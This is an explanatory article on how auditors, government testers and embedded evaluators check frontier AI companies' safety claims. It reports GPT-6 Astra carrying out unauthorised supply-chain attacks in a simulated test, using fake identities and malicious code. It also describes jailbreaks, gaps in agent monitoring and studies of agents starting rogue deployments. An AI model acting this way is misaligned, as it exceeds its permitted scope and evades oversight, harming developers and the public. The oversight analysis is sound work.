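
California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports through it. In Europe, the AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

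California's protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A contractor who grades a model's answers about viruses may be best placed to notice a misleading score but wouldn't qualify. In a small team, an anonymous report may reveal its author if only two or three people knew about the deleted run.

A reporting channel also needs officials who can follow up on tips. If an employee reports that a team discarded 12 runs, officials can check the claim against the run log, provided the law required the company to keep one. Without the log, they would have only the employee's account and the company's.

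### What an auditor in Illinois will look at

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. That section requires a developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

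The auditor therefore mainly checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, and may not run a new test of the model. If a framework promises an outside biology test before every release, the auditor can look for the contract, the test dates and the report, and will notice if the company released a model without the test.

Some company promises are too vague to audit. Anthropic commits in its policy to external evaluations "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Illinois's audits would be more useful if the state required frameworks to specify which tests a company will run and when.

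Yearly audits are also slow for an industry in which a company may release several models between audits. Auditors could still examine the records of a model no longer on sale, but their findings would come too late to affect its release.

The 2025 text of a California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors, run by a state agency. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out an audit that state law requires, though SB 53 doesn't itself require developers to have one. Anyone could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct, and the register would help a regulator find out whether an auditor has a record of complaints. Enrolment wouldn't show that an auditor is competent unless the agency tested applicants first.

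### What government testers have found

The American and British governments published their first joint test of an AI model in November 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they compared an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three other models. The updated Claude completed 90% of the hacking tasks meant for non-experts and 36% at apprentice level. It did worse than human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when it had specialised software. The testers also found jailbreaks that drew out answers the safeguards should have blocked.

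CAISI, the successor to the American institute in that test, has since completed more than 40 evaluations. Some covered unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has published few of the results, so outsiders can't tell how often it disagreed with a developer.

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Between one generation of a model and the next, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours. A regulator therefore learns little from a developer's report that its safeguards held unless the report also states how long testers spent trying to break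 them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the out-of-bounds attacks

In September 2026 UK AISI reported on how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in a simulated security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how the model attacked software outside the scope of its task. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. A supply-chain attack is one made through software that other people rely on.

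| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

The institute measured these percentages with the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity switched off. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. That reply may explain part of the result, but the model still occasionally completed an attack after the institute rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope.

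The institute regards simulation awareness as the main limitation. The model may have noticed that its targets weren't real and behaved differently as a result. It is hard to know whether the model would be more or less careful on the real internet, though the institute thought it might attempt the same thing there.

OpenAI had already disclosed similar behaviour when it confirmed that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It doesn't appear to have published its own figure for how often GPT-6 Astra carries out supply-chain attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the company missed the problem in its tests or found it and left it out. A regulator could find out by asking OpenAI for its results before showing it the institute's.

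### When the government's own test has a fault

UK AISI's next major result, in December 2026, shows that government tests need checking too. It came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberate weakness for a model to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it was able to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

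However, the institute had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. It disclosed the mistake and plans to correct it in later versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the institute had to turn off a standard Windows protection. Knowing these limits, a reader can treat the result as strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, and weaker evidence about whether they could get in.

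Press reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours probably describe its fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both times are useful, but an official deciding how quickly defenders must react could easily mistake one for the other.

OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version of the model, and that the public version had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). That is consistent with the institute's findings, because it measured what the model could do without those safeguards. Officials would need to test the released version too to learn how much the safeguards help.

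Government testers also depend on companies to cooperate. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the company's testing agreement with NIST was voluntary and that Anthropic "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems". CAISI can't block a new model the way American regulators could block Volkswagen's new cars.

Testing before public release can also start too late, because a company's staff may already have been using the model for some time. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. To check how safely a company uses its own models, someone has to examine the company as well as the model.

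### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about (METR).

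One of the faults left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR thought another would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's internal systems. A tester who could only send the model questions over the internet would have had almost no chance of finding either.

Charnock and colleagues explain that embedded evaluators can combine three kinds of evidence by attacking a safety system themselves, asking the people who run it how it works, and reading its past records. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches 95% of harmful actions by its agents. An evaluator could plant 100 such actions, ask staff what happens to alerts at weekends, and look up how long past alerts went unread. The evaluator might find that the 95% figure is accurate but that half the alerts sat unread until Monday.

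The pilot had one evaluator and covered only part of one system. METR's public account of it doesn't mention any check on whether staff handled alerts properly. The second embedded assessment, a six-day review at OpenAI of the Hugging Face attack, began only after the damage was done.

In September the chief executives of both companies promised to go further. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", and Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

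### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. It adds that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had started work. The team has desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share architectural details when a risk depends on them.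 Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Other evaluators get weaker terms. According to Reuters, Anthropic is setting up three levels:

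| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; can publicly dispute redactions | None |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to level 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, so the evaluator working on the subject that governments worry about most has the weakest right to publish. There is a reasonable case for extra care with material that could help someone build a weapon, but the redaction rules at levels 2 and 3 could already cover that. A right of approval would also let Anthropic withhold an embarrassing finding that contains nothing dangerous. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

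### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an earlier arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

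It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. METR expected them to get much better at this within months.

METR did not need the companies' approval to publish the public report, and it considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it. But they decided which of their own secrets METR could include, and could redact or anonymise the rest. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

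Any company could also have left quietly, for any reason, before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private results and dropped out, readers wouldn't know. A regulator could prevent this by requiring evaluators to disclose each assessment when it begins, before either side knows the outcome.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the report. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and computing credits. A regulator often has to compare companies, so it would need fuller findings than METR published.

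### When a finding should reach the government

METR's account of its three weeks at Anthropic doesn't describe any formal process that would have applied if the company had refused to fix the faults. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first report a serious concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if that person doesn't deal with it. Particularly serious or unresolved findings, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law, could go to a government body in a largely unredacted report.

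The last step, escalation to government, is the hardest to arrange voluntarily, because a developer may not invite evaluators who can send their findings to a prosecutor. Charnock and colleagues therefore leave it out of their starting recommendations and suggest adding it as the practice matures. Until then, a regulator may first learn of an unresolved danger from a public report, weeks after the evaluators found it, or may never learn of it if the company has redacted the details.

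A law could settle this by listing the findings that evaluators must report and protecting evaluators who report them. The list would have to be short and specific. Evaluators and developers could both recognise a finding such as "An agent obtained computing power that nobody had authorised, and the company has not closed the gap within 14 days". If the law said only "a serious safety concern", they would argue about what qualified just when a report was urgent.

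In some other industries, the inspectors inside a company work for the government. American law requires a federal inspector to be present when animals are slaughtered for meat. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and the main federal bank supervisor keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank examination but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. A bank can't choose its examiner or decide which records are off limits, and the examiner doesn't need a special procedure to report findings to the government.

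### Six evaluators and a very small pool

Six people can't read everything a company of thousands produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the team will spend most of its time just keeping up, and he regards the arrangement as a pilot. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but his view is plausible. If six evaluators each read 50 documents a day, and the company's staff and AI agents produced 30,000 a day, 99% would go unread.

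Evaluators can avoid some of this by choosing documents at random, so that the company can't predict which ones they will read. They can also arrive unannounced, as inspectors do at food and drug factories. Volkswagen's software could cheat emissions tests because the company knew exactly what the official test would look like.

More evaluators would help, but the pool is small and many in it already test models before release, so a new assessment could take the place of an existing one. Governments and companies also hire from the same pool. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one writer has joined the state office that receives developers' risk summaries, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

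While evaluators are scarce, a regulator could use the methods that take little work on every report and save the labor-intensive ones for the reports that matter most. For example, it might inspect records whenever a score is close to a danger threshold, and order a new test when the records don't settle the matter. It should also pick a few reassuring reports at random for a full check, or developers would learn which kinds of report never get one.

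### Does heavy checking slow releases or favour large firms?

Checks take time as well as money. A government test that must finish before a model is released can delay the launch, especially if the testers find something and need to repeat the work. Embedded evaluators cause less delay because they can examine a model while the company is still training it. Incidents also cause delays. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Charnock and colleagues. An assessment that prevented one such incident could save more time than it took.

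The worry about large firms is better founded. If an embedded team cost a developer $3 million a year in staff time, security and computing (an invented figure), that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.006% for one that earns $50 billion. When Anthropic called for stricter federal rules in June 2026, including regular use of independent evaluators, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

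A rule isn't wrong just because a company has an interest in it, but that interest is a good reason to base the heaviest duties on company size. California already exempts developers with revenue under $500 million from most of its requirements, and bank supervisors are permanently present only at the largest banks. An AI regulator could likewise ask every covered developer for retained records and signed statements, and require embedded teams only at the few companies with the most capable models. A small company that trained an unusually dangerous model would still need a thorough check, so the duties should also depend on the model's capabilities.

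Voluntary checking is also unfair to the companies that agree to it. They take on legal and reputational risks that their competitors avoid by refusing access, which could make companies less willing to volunteer. If the law required the same access from every developer of comparable models, the companies that now volunteer would no longer be the only ones with published faults.
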